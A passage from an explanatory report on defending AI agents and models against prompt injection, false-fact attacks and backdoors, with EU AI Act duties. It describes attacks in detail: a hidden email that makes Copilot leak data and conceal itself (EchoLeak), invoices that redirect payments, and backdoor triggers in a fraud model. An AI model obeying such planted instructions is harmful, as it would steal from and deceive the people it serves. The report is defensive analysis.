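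trust of a combined value = lowest trust among its sources

an action may run only if the trust of its inputs ≥ the trust that the action requires

A summary of an untrusted email is therefore also untrusted. SPA also keeps the labels on saved data. In the researchers' example, an agent retrieves an invoice containing an attacker's account number on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". The account number is still labelled untrusted, so the check can block the payment.

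Labels can disappear when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A note hidden in the applicant database contained an instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well. The coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions and sent the email.

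In wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and 0.0% when the agents also exchanged untrusted data through a separate channel. The separate channel reduced the number of completed tasks, but only modestly for the strongest models.

### False facts that contain no instruction

An attacker doesn't have to give the agent an instruction. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a November study from Amazon, tested seven defences against attacks that leave the agent's task in place but change its outcome. In one case, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives the figure as $1,074.99. Some versions of the evidence contain a demand for that amount, others cite an invented refund policy, and others only state that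 the authorised total is $1,074.99.

One defence tried to find and remove manipulative text in what the agent read. This cut the success rate of direct demands from 15.0% to 2.4%, but the rate for false statements about the current facts fell only from 18.6% to 12.1%. *MetaPI* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a model trained to separate instructions from data. A forged delivery address can get past such training because the agent needs an address to do its job.

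Least privilege did little better when Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Progent, which blocked only five of 64 tampered actions with one model and three of 52 with another. The agent needed the refund tool, and the tampering changed only the amount.

Researchers have proposed asking which source has the authority to settle each question. A buyer can say why they want a refund, but the order record determines how much they get. Telling the models which sources to trust in each setting cut the overall success rate of attacks from 17.0% to 8.9% without reducing the number of tasks completed. The researchers warn that the benefit may be smaller elsewhere, because they built the test cases on the same principle. A model can also ignore such instructions, so a firm that wants a guarantee has to enforce the rule in ordinary software.

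For the invoice assistant, the software could take the account number only from the supplier database and the amount only from the firm's purchase order. The invoice would then prompt a payment without supplying either value. The software would hold a false invoice for goods nobody ordered, because it would match no purchase order. The firm would need another check for bills that never have a purchase order, such as electricity bills.

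### The cost in completed tasks

In early tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks and still completed many tasks. Those tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent can plan most tasks from the user's request alone. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. It introduced 60 tasks that all require such a change, for example because a shop's checkout page has an instruction to log in first.

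The table compares results from three evaluations. They used different tasks and attacks, so the figures are comparable only within each evaluation.

| Evaluation | Design | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, average of five models | No defence | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, average of five models | Removal of suspicious text | 6.6% | 98.0% |
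| Zhang and colleagues, average of five models | Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, average of five models | CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |
| Li and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No defence | 20.6% | 51.7% |
| Li and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Progent | 1.6% | 25.0% |
| Li and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Girrens and Wang, GPT-5.4 nano | Fixed plan | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| Girrens and Wang, GPT-5.4 nano | Fixed plan with labels | 0.0% | 29.0% |

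In separate evaluations, Progent stopped most of Li and colleagues' attacks but hardly any of Zhang and colleagues' attacks. The likely reason is that Li and colleagues' attacks try to make the agent do a different task, which often requires a tool it has no permission to use. Zhang and colleagues' attacks use tools the original task already needs.

Some of CaMeL's low attack success rates reflect how little the agents did. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents with CaMeL completed about 14% as many ordinary tasks as undefended ones. If an undefended agent skipped the other 86% of its work at random, attacks on it would succeed about 2.4% of the time, not far above CaMeL's 1.3%. *MetaPI* recorded no successful attacks on CaMeL, but in many runs the agent never reached the planted text. The best evidence for CaMeL is therefore its design, which prevents an injection from adding an action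 to the plan.

Labels interfere with ordinary work because that work depends on outside information. In Girrens and Wang's tests, the label check stopped about 53% of runs, usually because the plan used outside data in an action that required trusted data. A rule that payments may depend only on trusted data would stop the invoice assistant from using the amount on any invoice, genuine or not.

Better models may reduce some of these drawbacks. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of two models from 2025, CaMeL completed 21.1% of ordinary tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 6.7% with DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers used their own adaptations of the defences, so the original systems might do better. But even a very capable model cannot write a complete plan if the next step depends on something it has not yet read; it can only prepare more branches.

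### Matching limits to the stakes

The obvious objection to strict limits is that they make agents much less useful. David C highlights a proposal to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant that had just read a supplier's invoice could not make payments from the firm's bank account, because the supplier has no right to do so. The Record reports that the proposal's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Li and colleagues' results support the objection, at least for agents that have to handle unforeseen tasks.

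The objection is weaker for narrow jobs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and recommend building agents for particular tasks instead. Paying an invoice takes almost the same steps every time, so a fixed plan should limit the firm's agent much less than it limited agents in open-ended tests.

Limits can also vary with the possible loss. *Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes levels of control based on risk, and Girrens and Wang suggest setting a separate trust requirement for each value, or raising a value's trust after an explicit check. The invoice firm could use rules like these:

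| Payment | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|
| Up to €5,000, to an established account, matching a purchase order | Pay |
| Up to €5,000, to a new supplier's account, matching a purchase order | Pay, until the week's total for new accounts reaches €20,000 |
| More than €5,000, matching a purchase order | Prepare the payment for a clerk to confirm |
| Any amount, with a changed account number or no matching order | Hold the payment until someone calls the supplier on the number already on file |

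The €18,400 payment to the packaging supplier is above the €5,000 limit for automatic payment, so it would wait for a clerk. If nine in ten of the firm's 10,000 invoices a year qualified for automatic payment, staff would handle the other 1,000, or about four each working day. The firm would have to check that estimate against its own invoices. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging such controls by the legitimate actions they block and the work they create for users, as well as by the attacks they stop. If clerks had to handle forty payments a day, the firm could raise the limit, knowing how much more it could lose on each payment.

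## Monitoring, human review and recovery when evidence may be forged

The firm's payment rules require a clerk to confirm most payments above €5,000. This is a fairly good defence against misreadings, because a misread invoice often contains a visible error, such as an account number that is a digit short or an amount ten times the usual one. An attacker takes care to avoid such errors. The clerk may also see only what the deceived assistant displays, which could be the right supplier, the expected €18,400 and an account number that nobody knows by heart.

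### EchoLeak and what the user saw

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files, shows how little evidence of an attack a person may see. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how researchers at the company Aim Security found the flaw. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, it could retrieve that email along with internal documents and send confidential details to the outsider's server, without the employee clicking on anything.

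The researchers got past Microsoft's detector for injected instructions, its filter for links in Copilot's answers and its list of permitted websites. They worded the email as a normal request to a colleague and included an instruction not to mention the email in the answer. The employee would have seen a plausible answer and perhaps what looked like a broken image. Copilot showed no approval prompt, and a prompt that displayed only the answer would have given the employee nothing to object to. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers.

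### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Even when a request for approval is truthful, people may not review it carefully. They may rely too heavily on a machine's output (automation bias) or become less careful after answering too many requests (approval fatigue).

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. There were three groups:

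- People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven.
- People who decided only on the ten actions that a model had picked out for review blocked 53.9%, although the model had picked out all seven.
- People who set their own rules in advance blocked about 40%. They mostly chose "ask me", and then approved two-thirds of the out-of-task actions they were asked about.

The first group spent about eight seconds on each decision. No real money was at stake, which may have made people careless, and some of the seven actions were fairly harmless. But the requests gave the recipient or amount accurately, and no attacker had disguised them. The second group's result is also discouraging for plans to pair a good detector with a human reviewer.

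Reviewers seem to become less careful with experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who reviewed code written by AI agents, using 11,429 reviews from public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Some of the extra approvals may have been justified by improvements in the agents' code, whose quality the researchers could not measure directly. However, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

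Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, including some of those 80, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time.

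*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often over time, rotating them between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI. Yu and colleagues also suggest rechecking long runs of approvals. The invoice firm could measure its clerks' vigilance directly by planting one forged payment request a week, with the payment disabled. If the clerks caught 47 of 52 in a year, their catch rate for that kind of forgery would be about 90%.

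### Confirming facts through a separate channel

The clerk needs to confirm important facts through a channel the attacker does not control, because more vigilance doesn't help if everything the clerk looks at is false. The table shows which checks would reveal a wrong account number. In every column except the last, the visible part of the invoice gives the supplier's real number.

| What the clerk checks | Misread number | Hidden note | False database record | False record and matching forged invoice |
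|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's summary | No | No | No | No |
| The supplier database | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The invoice itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The supplier, by phone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The phone call works only if the clerk has the right phone number. An attacker who can change the account number in a database can probably change the phone number beside it, so the firm should keep a copy elsewhere, such as in the original contract. The clerk also has to be the one who calls, since an attacker can ring the firm and imitate the supplier's voice.

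A second AI model is not a separate channel if it reads the same invoice and database. It might resist a hidden note that misled the first model, but it cannot detect that a record is false.

Calls take time, so the firm should use them only to check facts where a mistake would be expensive. If 200 suppliers a year change their account numbers and each call takes 15 minutes, the calls take 50 hours a year. That staff time costs much less than losing even a few payments of €18,400.

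### Monitoring for attacks as well as drift

Drift monitoring and attack monitoring can use the same logs, but they look for different things.

| | Drift monitoring | Attack monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Averages over many records | Individual records, senders and sequences of events |
| Typical warning | Errors rise slowly across many suppliers | One sender submits 40 versions of an invoice, each worded slightly differently |
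| Small numbers of odd records | Usually ignored | Often the main evidence |
| First response | Find out what changed, then perhaps retrain | Hold the affected actions and investigate the source |

The 40 versions are an example of probing, in which an attacker tests what the system will accept. A cautious attacker would send each one from a different email address, so the firm should also look for coordinated sources, meaning senders that seem unrelated but share a bank account, a document template or a registration date.

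Rare triggers are harder to find because nobody knows what to look for. One approach is to look for what the system's errors have in common. The bank's fraud model normally misses 200 frauds a month, and the attacker's backdoor, triggered by amounts ending in 37 cents, added 20. If the cents are normally spread evenly, about two of the 200 ordinary misses should end in 37. The bank would find about 22 among 220, ten times as many as expected. The same 20 payments would barely move a drift index. But the bank can search only the frauds it eventually hears about.

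Monitoring can also miss an attack if it covers the wrong systems. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 flaw in which a crafted email could make ChatGPT's research agent send out data from a user's inbox. The request came from the agent's servers, so a company that monitored only its employees' computers might not have detected it. A firm that uses a hosted agent therefore needs logs from the supplier.

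Many firms use AI to read their logs, but the logs contain text that attackers wrote. A hidden note that deceives the invoice assistant might also deceive a model that summarises the assistant's activity. Software with fixed rules should therefore raise the most important alarms, such as an alarm for a payment above the limit to a new account.

### One real alarm in about a thousand

Suppose a large company's systems read one million documents a day, ten of which are malicious. A detector catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On an average day it raises 9.5 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones:

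share of alarms that are real = 9.5 / (9.5 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.095%

Although the detector is accurate, only about one in 1,054 of its alarms is real, because harmless documents are so common that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the attacks. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave only about one real alarm in 106.

If each alarm took two minutes to check, the company would need more than 40 people working full time. Each would check about 1,200 alarms a week and find only about one real one, so they would soon learn to expect false alarms. McNamara's *Threat hunters think about AI risk differently* cites a 2024 survey which found that security centres ignore 62% of alerts and that analysts' accuracy falls by 40% after long shifts. If the company's staff ignored 62% of alarms at random, they would examine fewer than four of the ten malicious documents.

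The detector is still useful because it reduces a million documents to about ten thousand, in which attacks are 95 times as common. The company can then narrow these down by checking what each document would cause the system to do. Suppose 2% of the harmless flagged documents would cause it to make a payment or send data outside the company, and one in ten of those involves an account or address the company has never used.

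| Documents remaining | Malicious | Harmless | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 999,990 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Flagged by the detector | 9.5 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,054 |
| Would also make a payment or send data out | 9.5 | 200 | 1 in 22 |
| Would also use a new account or address | 9.5 | 20 | 1 in 3 |

Two or three people could check the last group carefully. These filters are harder to evade than one based on wording, because a thief generally has to move the money to a new account. They would miss other attacks, such as a document that plants a false fact in an agent's memory for later use, so the company would need different filters for those.

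Software can respond to the other alarms automatically. It could let the assistant summarise a flagged document but not act on it, which would inconvenience the senders of 1% of documents. The company can also keep the alarms and search them later, because once somebody confirms an attack, earlier alarms from the same sender are much more worth investigating.

At a small firm, the volume of alarms may not be a problem. The invoice firm receives 10,000 invoices a year, so the same detector would raise about 100 false alarms, or two a week. A clerk could check every alarm, even if nearly all of them were false.

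Even if attackers didn't adapt, the detector would miss one malicious document every two days, or about 180 a year. If they practised until it caught only half their documents, it would miss five a day and raise as many false alarms as before. To contain the harm from missed documents, the company has to limit what the system can do.

### The Binance theft

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026, but one that got through cost $6.3 billion. If no others got through, that loss occurred even though Binance blocked about 98% of the attempts.

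*Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) and *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) give Binance's account of the theft. In June, an engineer on the team that builds the company's wallets (the systems that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) downloaded a malicious developer tool. Binance detected it, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then, the attackers had learned who the engineer's colleagues were and what they did.

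In September, a fake recruiter approached another engineer, who was looking for a job. After several interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test containing malware that Binance's security software did not detect. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two wallet developers' systems. The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) reports that the attackers used the tool to reach a deployment token, a credential for installing software on the company's servers.

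Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to make Binance's own signing service authorise transfers. The first transactions took almost $400 million. Binance received an alert and began to investigate, but another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left before it could stop the attack, and about 50 more transactions followed. According to Greig, the company said it lost valuable time during the attack working out special procedures for revoking access. By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, but North Korea denied involvement.

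People disagree about how much AI mattered in the Binance hack. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI was the only new element. The other steps used a fake recruiter, malicious files, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and Segal says "none of it required a model".

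Others suspect that the attackers also had AI. Constantin's *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (2026) reports that security experts see signs of AI in the precision of recent thefts and think it may have helped the attackers research targets and deceive employees. The article says this is unconfirmed. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), a South Korean lawyer, also thought AI use likely in a column whose title translates as *Record 8.4 Trillion Won Withdrawn: Was AI Used?*, but he inferred this mainly from how well defended the target was. Skilled people could also have carried out a precise attack on a well-defended target without AI. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames AI-assisted programming, because the first engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool. But the attackers used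 the tool only as bait, and other popular software could have worked as well.

Segal's account fits the public evidence best, though it leaves the internal tool's exact role unclear. Binance calls the tool "compromised", but Greig's account of the company's report does not explain how. The attackers may have fed it crafted text, which would be an adversarial input, or just used it with the engineer's access, which would be a conventional break-in through a tool that contained a model. Either way, one engineer's access to the tool helped the attackers reach systems that could move billions of dollars, and tighter permissions would have made that harder.

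### Responding to a suspected attack

Binance's improvised response shows why a firm should rehearse before it needs to. Suppose the packaging supplier phones the invoice firm to say that the €18,400 never arrived. If the firm treats this as a misreading, it will correct the payment and carry on. If it suspects an attack, it has more to do:

1. Preserve the evidence. The firm copies the invoice file, the assistant's logs and memory, and the database record with its history before anyone corrects them. Lee recommends logs that show what the AI read, which functions it ran and who approved important actions. The assistant must not be able to edit those logs, and the firm should limit how long it keeps personal data in them.
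2. Stop the affected actions. The firm revokes the assistant's permission to make payments and asks its bank to recall the money. This should happen at the same time as the first step, and it should not involve wiping anything. The assistant can go on reading invoices if people handle the payments.
3. Find every system that shares the source. If the false account number came from the supplier database, any other software that uses the database is also affected. If it came from a hidden note, the firm searches for other invoices from that sender and for copies of the note in the assistant's memory.
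4. Return to a trusted version. Somebody changed the database record three weeks before the payment, so last night's backup contains the false number too. The firm needs a copy from before the attacker's first access, and then has to verify each later change before restoring it.
5. Retest. The firm tries the original attack and several variations on the repaired system, as well as ordinary invoices. A test on ordinary invoices alone would have passed before the repair.

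The third and fourth steps depend on knowing when the attack began, which can be much earlier than it seems. Binance dealt with the infected computer in June, but the attackers used what they had learned from it to choose their next target. Attackers still have the information after the machine is replaced, so the firm should also warn the people whose names and roles were exposed.

### Retraining and removing poison

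Retraining on recent data is the usual fix for drift, but it can keep poisoned data in the training set or add more. Suppose the bank retrains its fraud model every month on the past year's payments. The attacker's 300 planted payments would drop out within a year if the attacker added no more, but the attacker can keep 300 in the training data indefinitely by adding 25 a month. An invoice assistant that learns from completed payments has a similar weakness, because every redirected payment that nobody has reported becomes an example of a correct one.

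A firm should stop automatic retraining as soon as it suspects poisoning. It should also keep the current model for investigators, because a retrained model may behave differently and still be unsafe.

A firm can remove poison from a document store or an agent's memory if it finds and deletes every copy, including notes the agent wrote after obeying a planted instruction. Removing poison from a trained model is much less certain. In the experiments described earlier, clean training switched off one backdoor but hardly affected another, and the TrojAI teams could not be sure of removing a backdoor even after finding it.

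The most dependable method is to remove the planted records and train again from a version that predates them. This is affordable for a fraud model but extremely expensive for a large language model. It also requires good records of where the data came from, because if the bank identifies only 200 of the 300 planted payments, the other 100 might be enough to recreate the backdoor.

Splitting the training data into parts reduces the work somewhat. If the bank had used 500 parts and trained a separate model on each, 300 planted records assigned at random would affect about 226 models, and the bank could leave the other 274 unchanged.

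Once the bank knows the trigger, it can test the repair. To be 95% confident that the backdoor now works less than 1% of the time, the bank needs to run 299 varied tests in which the backdoor never works. Without the trigger, a clean result means very little, because the backdoor was hidden from ordinary tests.

### Who should own this work

An attack on an AI system may not clearly be any one department's responsibility, as with the planted payments at the bank. McNamara, who hunts for intruders for the US Army, recommends involving security staff from the time an organisation chooses a system. Lee wants the security and legal departments to review the system together.

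One person should have overall responsibility, including for work that falls between teams. At the invoice firm, this could be the head of security. The accounts department would still run the phone checks and set payment limits, because it knows what a normal payment looks like. The people who maintain the assistant would keep earlier versions and control retraining, while the lawyers would make sure the supplier's contract covers repairs, access to logs and prompt notice of incidents. A small firm may give several of these jobs to the same person, but whoever approves payments should not also be the only person able to change suppliers' details.

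Someone must also be able to stop the assistant at any hour without waiting for a meeting. The firm should name that person in advance and promise not to blame them for a false alarm, since a day without automatic payments costs little compared with a continuing theft.

Staff need a similar promise. Segal points out that an engineer who ran malware during a job interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to looking for another job. He had no information that this happened at Binance. He suggests that companies announce beforehand that they won't punish anyone for reporting such a mistake, which costs almost nothing.

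### What to disclose without helping attackers

The firm must also decide what to tell other people. Some laws require reports by a deadline, but even where no such law applies, other users of the same assistant may need a warning. Disclosing too much detail too early would give attackers a working method while those users were still exposed.

Researchers privately told Microsoft about EchoLeak in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June, when customers no longer had to do anything. Fixing a flaw before publishing its details works well when one company can repair every copy, but less well for a poisoned dataset that thousands of developers have already downloaded, because the publisher cannot fix their models and may not know who they are. In that case, the publisher should quickly release the affected version's hash and the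 dates it was available, so that developers can check whether they used it.

A victim whose losses are already public has less time. On 30 October, the day after the theft, Binance published a *Security Incident Update* with an estimated loss, a suspected cause and its first steps in response. It called the cause preliminary and promised a technical report, which followed on 3 November. By then, according to Greig, Binance had closed the entry points it had identified. The update put the frozen assets at about $3 billion and the later figure was $2.85 billion, but customers were still better off having the rough figure early.

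If the invoice firm found a hidden note, it could send the exact wording to the assistant's supplier and give its bank the thief's account number. It could also warn the supplier's other customers that someone was using invoices to redirect payments, and tell them which version of the assistant was affected and what to look for in their logs. It should withhold the wording from the public until the supplier has tested a fix. Even then, it should keep its detector's thresholds private, since a thief could use them to design an invoice that evades detection.

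## What laws and standards require, and who is responsible

So far the invoice firm has chosen its own precautions, but the European Union's AI Act will require developers to protect certain systems against attackers as well as errors. The main requirement, Article 15, applies to "high-risk" systems. Most of these are used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. The others are part of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices.

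Paying invoices is not on the list, and the entry for credit scoring explicitly excludes AI that detects financial fraud. Article 15 therefore covers neither the invoice assistant nor the bank's fraud model, although criminals have reason to attack both. It does cover a model that scores job applicants, like the one in David C's example, where a candidate hid instructions in a CV.

### Errors and attacks in Article 15

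The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system (or has it developed) and sells it under its own name. Paragraph 4 on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It suggests technical redundancy, such as backups and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later decisions.

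Paragraph 5 requires systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The paragraph lists data poisoning, adversarial examples, model flaws, attacks on confidentiality and tampering with pre-trained components. It does not mention prompt injection, but the candidate's hidden text fits the description of an input designed to make the model make a mistake.

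A measure that works well for paragraph 4 can be useless for paragraph 5. If two scoring systems each independently misread 1% of CVs, both will misread the same CV only 0.01% of the time. But hidden text that fools one copy of a model will usually fool an identical backup too.

Some of the wording limits the duty. Technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and the specific measures apply only "where appropriate". A provider could therefore argue that a defence was too expensive, or that nobody had used a particular attack on hiring software before. "Unauthorised third parties" is also ambiguous, because a job applicant is authorised to submit a CV. The more sensible reading is that the applicant has no authority to alter the model's output, but it would help if regulators confirmed this.

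*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) compares these provisions with machine learning research and finds shortcomings. One difficulty is that the robustness and cybersecurity requirements both call for resistance to disruptions in performance. The technical literature separates natural changes in data from deliberate ones, but a provider that sees accuracy fall suddenly may not know which kind caused it, and therefore which paragraph it has breached.

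The Act is more specific about measuring accuracy than security. Providers must declare accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires them to state the level of cybersecurity they tested for, but it doesn't prescribe a measure or require details such as the testers' budget. Providers of hiring systems assess their own compliance, so no outsider has to examine the product before it goes on sale.

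### The new dates and the exemption for older systems

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them by 16 months to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and by 12 months to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Legislators said compliance would have been more expensive than expected because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

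Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If a company sells one copy of a hiring product in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new customers without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The exemption could discourage security updates. Retraining a model to resist a new attack might count as a significant change, which would end the exemption and subject the provider to every requirement for high-risk systems. Regulators could prevent this by stating that security fixes are not significant changes.

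Once the rules apply, a provider that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

### A draft standard for attacks

Technical standards should tell providers what "appropriate" means in practice. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard against the Act and can list it in the EU's Official Journal. Once a standard is listed, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers.

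CEN-CENELEC released the draft standard for paragraph 5, prEN 18282, for comment in May (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). It has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of the five kinds of attack. Its testing chapter covers resistance to poisoning, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red-teaming and pass criteria. It counts tampering with retrieved documents as data poisoning and defines direct and indirect prompt injection. All of this would be new to a team that had tested only for accuracy and drift.

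The draft also lets providers use an alternative when a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as they justify it in their documentation. It offers no guarantee against all attacks, which is realistic. It defines cybersecurity risk as a combination of the size of a loss and the probability of an incident, so a provider could repeat the mistakes that Brown and Cox found in terrorism planning.

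Public comments closed on 15 July, according to the German standards body DIN's page *Artificial intelligence* (2026). That month, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, listed the cybersecurity standard as still in development and the quality management standard, EN 18286, as published.

The standards bodies have shortened their procedure to save time. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if national members approve a draft at the comment stage, the bodies can skip the final vote and address the comments in the next version. They could therefore publish a security standard with a weakness that somebody has already pointed out. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned of lost consensus and unintended consequences.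 In late November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the bodies write AI standards.

A provider may not need the AI standard. Under the July amendment, a high-risk system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for hardware and software, also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it also means that protection against poisoning depends on whether the assessment under that law covered attacks on the model or only conventional weaknesses such as default passwords.

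### Duties on the most capable models

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer to carry out and document adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The law firm Steptoe confirms that the July amendment did not defer these duties.

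These duties help the buyer of an invoice assistant less than one might expect. The adversarial testing is meant to find and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms such as help with building weapons. A developer could test thoroughly for those without measuring how often a hidden note redirects a payment. The duty to protect the model applies most clearly to theft or tampering by an intruder. It is less clear whether it covers 250 poisoned web pages that the developer collected unknowingly.

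### Is an unused backdoor a serious incident?

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page, covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If the maker of a hiring product discovers that somebody planted a backdoor in it, but finds no sign that anyone has used the trigger, its duty to report under Article 73 depends on whether the backdoor has led to one of these harms.

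An unused backdoor has probably not led to any of these, so on the plain wording it is not a serious incident. The drafting history supports this reading, because the Commission's 2021 proposal also covered incidents that "might have led or might lead" to harm, and legislators removed those words. One could argue that a compromised hiring system already breaches a legal duty that protects fundamental rights, such as the duty to keep personal data secure, but that would depend on what the backdoor did.

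The provider may still have to tell the authorities under Article 20, which requires a provider to correct a system that does not comply with the Act. If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate and inform the authorities immediately. A backdoor that lets unqualified people past a screening for nurses would very likely present such a risk. This duty starts in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules.

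The duty to report incidents under Article 73 formally began in August 2026. But it has little practical effect until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. The exemption for older systems appears to cover the reporting duty too. Deadlines range from two to 15 days depending on the incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting form in September 2025.

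The Cyber Resilience Act has a lower threshold for reporting, since an attack need not have done serious damage. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products, meaning one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. They must give a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. They must also report severe security incidents, including some that could compromise important data or functions but have not done so. Unlike the AI Act's high-risk rules, these reporting duties cover products that were already on the market.

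| What the company knows | Serious incident under the AI Act | Reportable under the Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Its own testers found a way to fool the model | No | No |
| Somebody planted a backdoor, but nobody has used it | Probably not | Possibly, as a severe incident |
| An attacker used the backdoor but caused no serious harm | Probably not | Yes |
| An attacker used it and a patient died | Yes | Yes |

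The right-hand column applies only if the law covers the product. The law covers software that customers install and any remote processing that software depends on. It generally does not cover services that customers reach only through a website, which include many AI tools.

If every language model can be fooled by some hidden text, a manufacturer reporting prompt injection might have to treat each new wording as a separate vulnerability, or treat the whole weakness as a single vulnerability that attackers have been exploiting for years. The authorities would learn little from either kind of report. It would be more useful to report new techniques and the product versions they work on.

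### What the voluntary documents add

Several governments have published security guidance that organisations can use before any of these laws apply to them. Britain's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles and assigns tasks to developers, system operators and the people who control data. In early 2026 the standards body ETSI published EN 304 223, a European standard based on the code. Both are voluntary, and following the ETSI standard does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

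Because developers may discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, the code requires them to record where they obtained public training data so that they can trace it later. It also calls for hashes for models that developers share, recovery plans that can restore a known good version, and threat modelling that includes attacks specific to AI.

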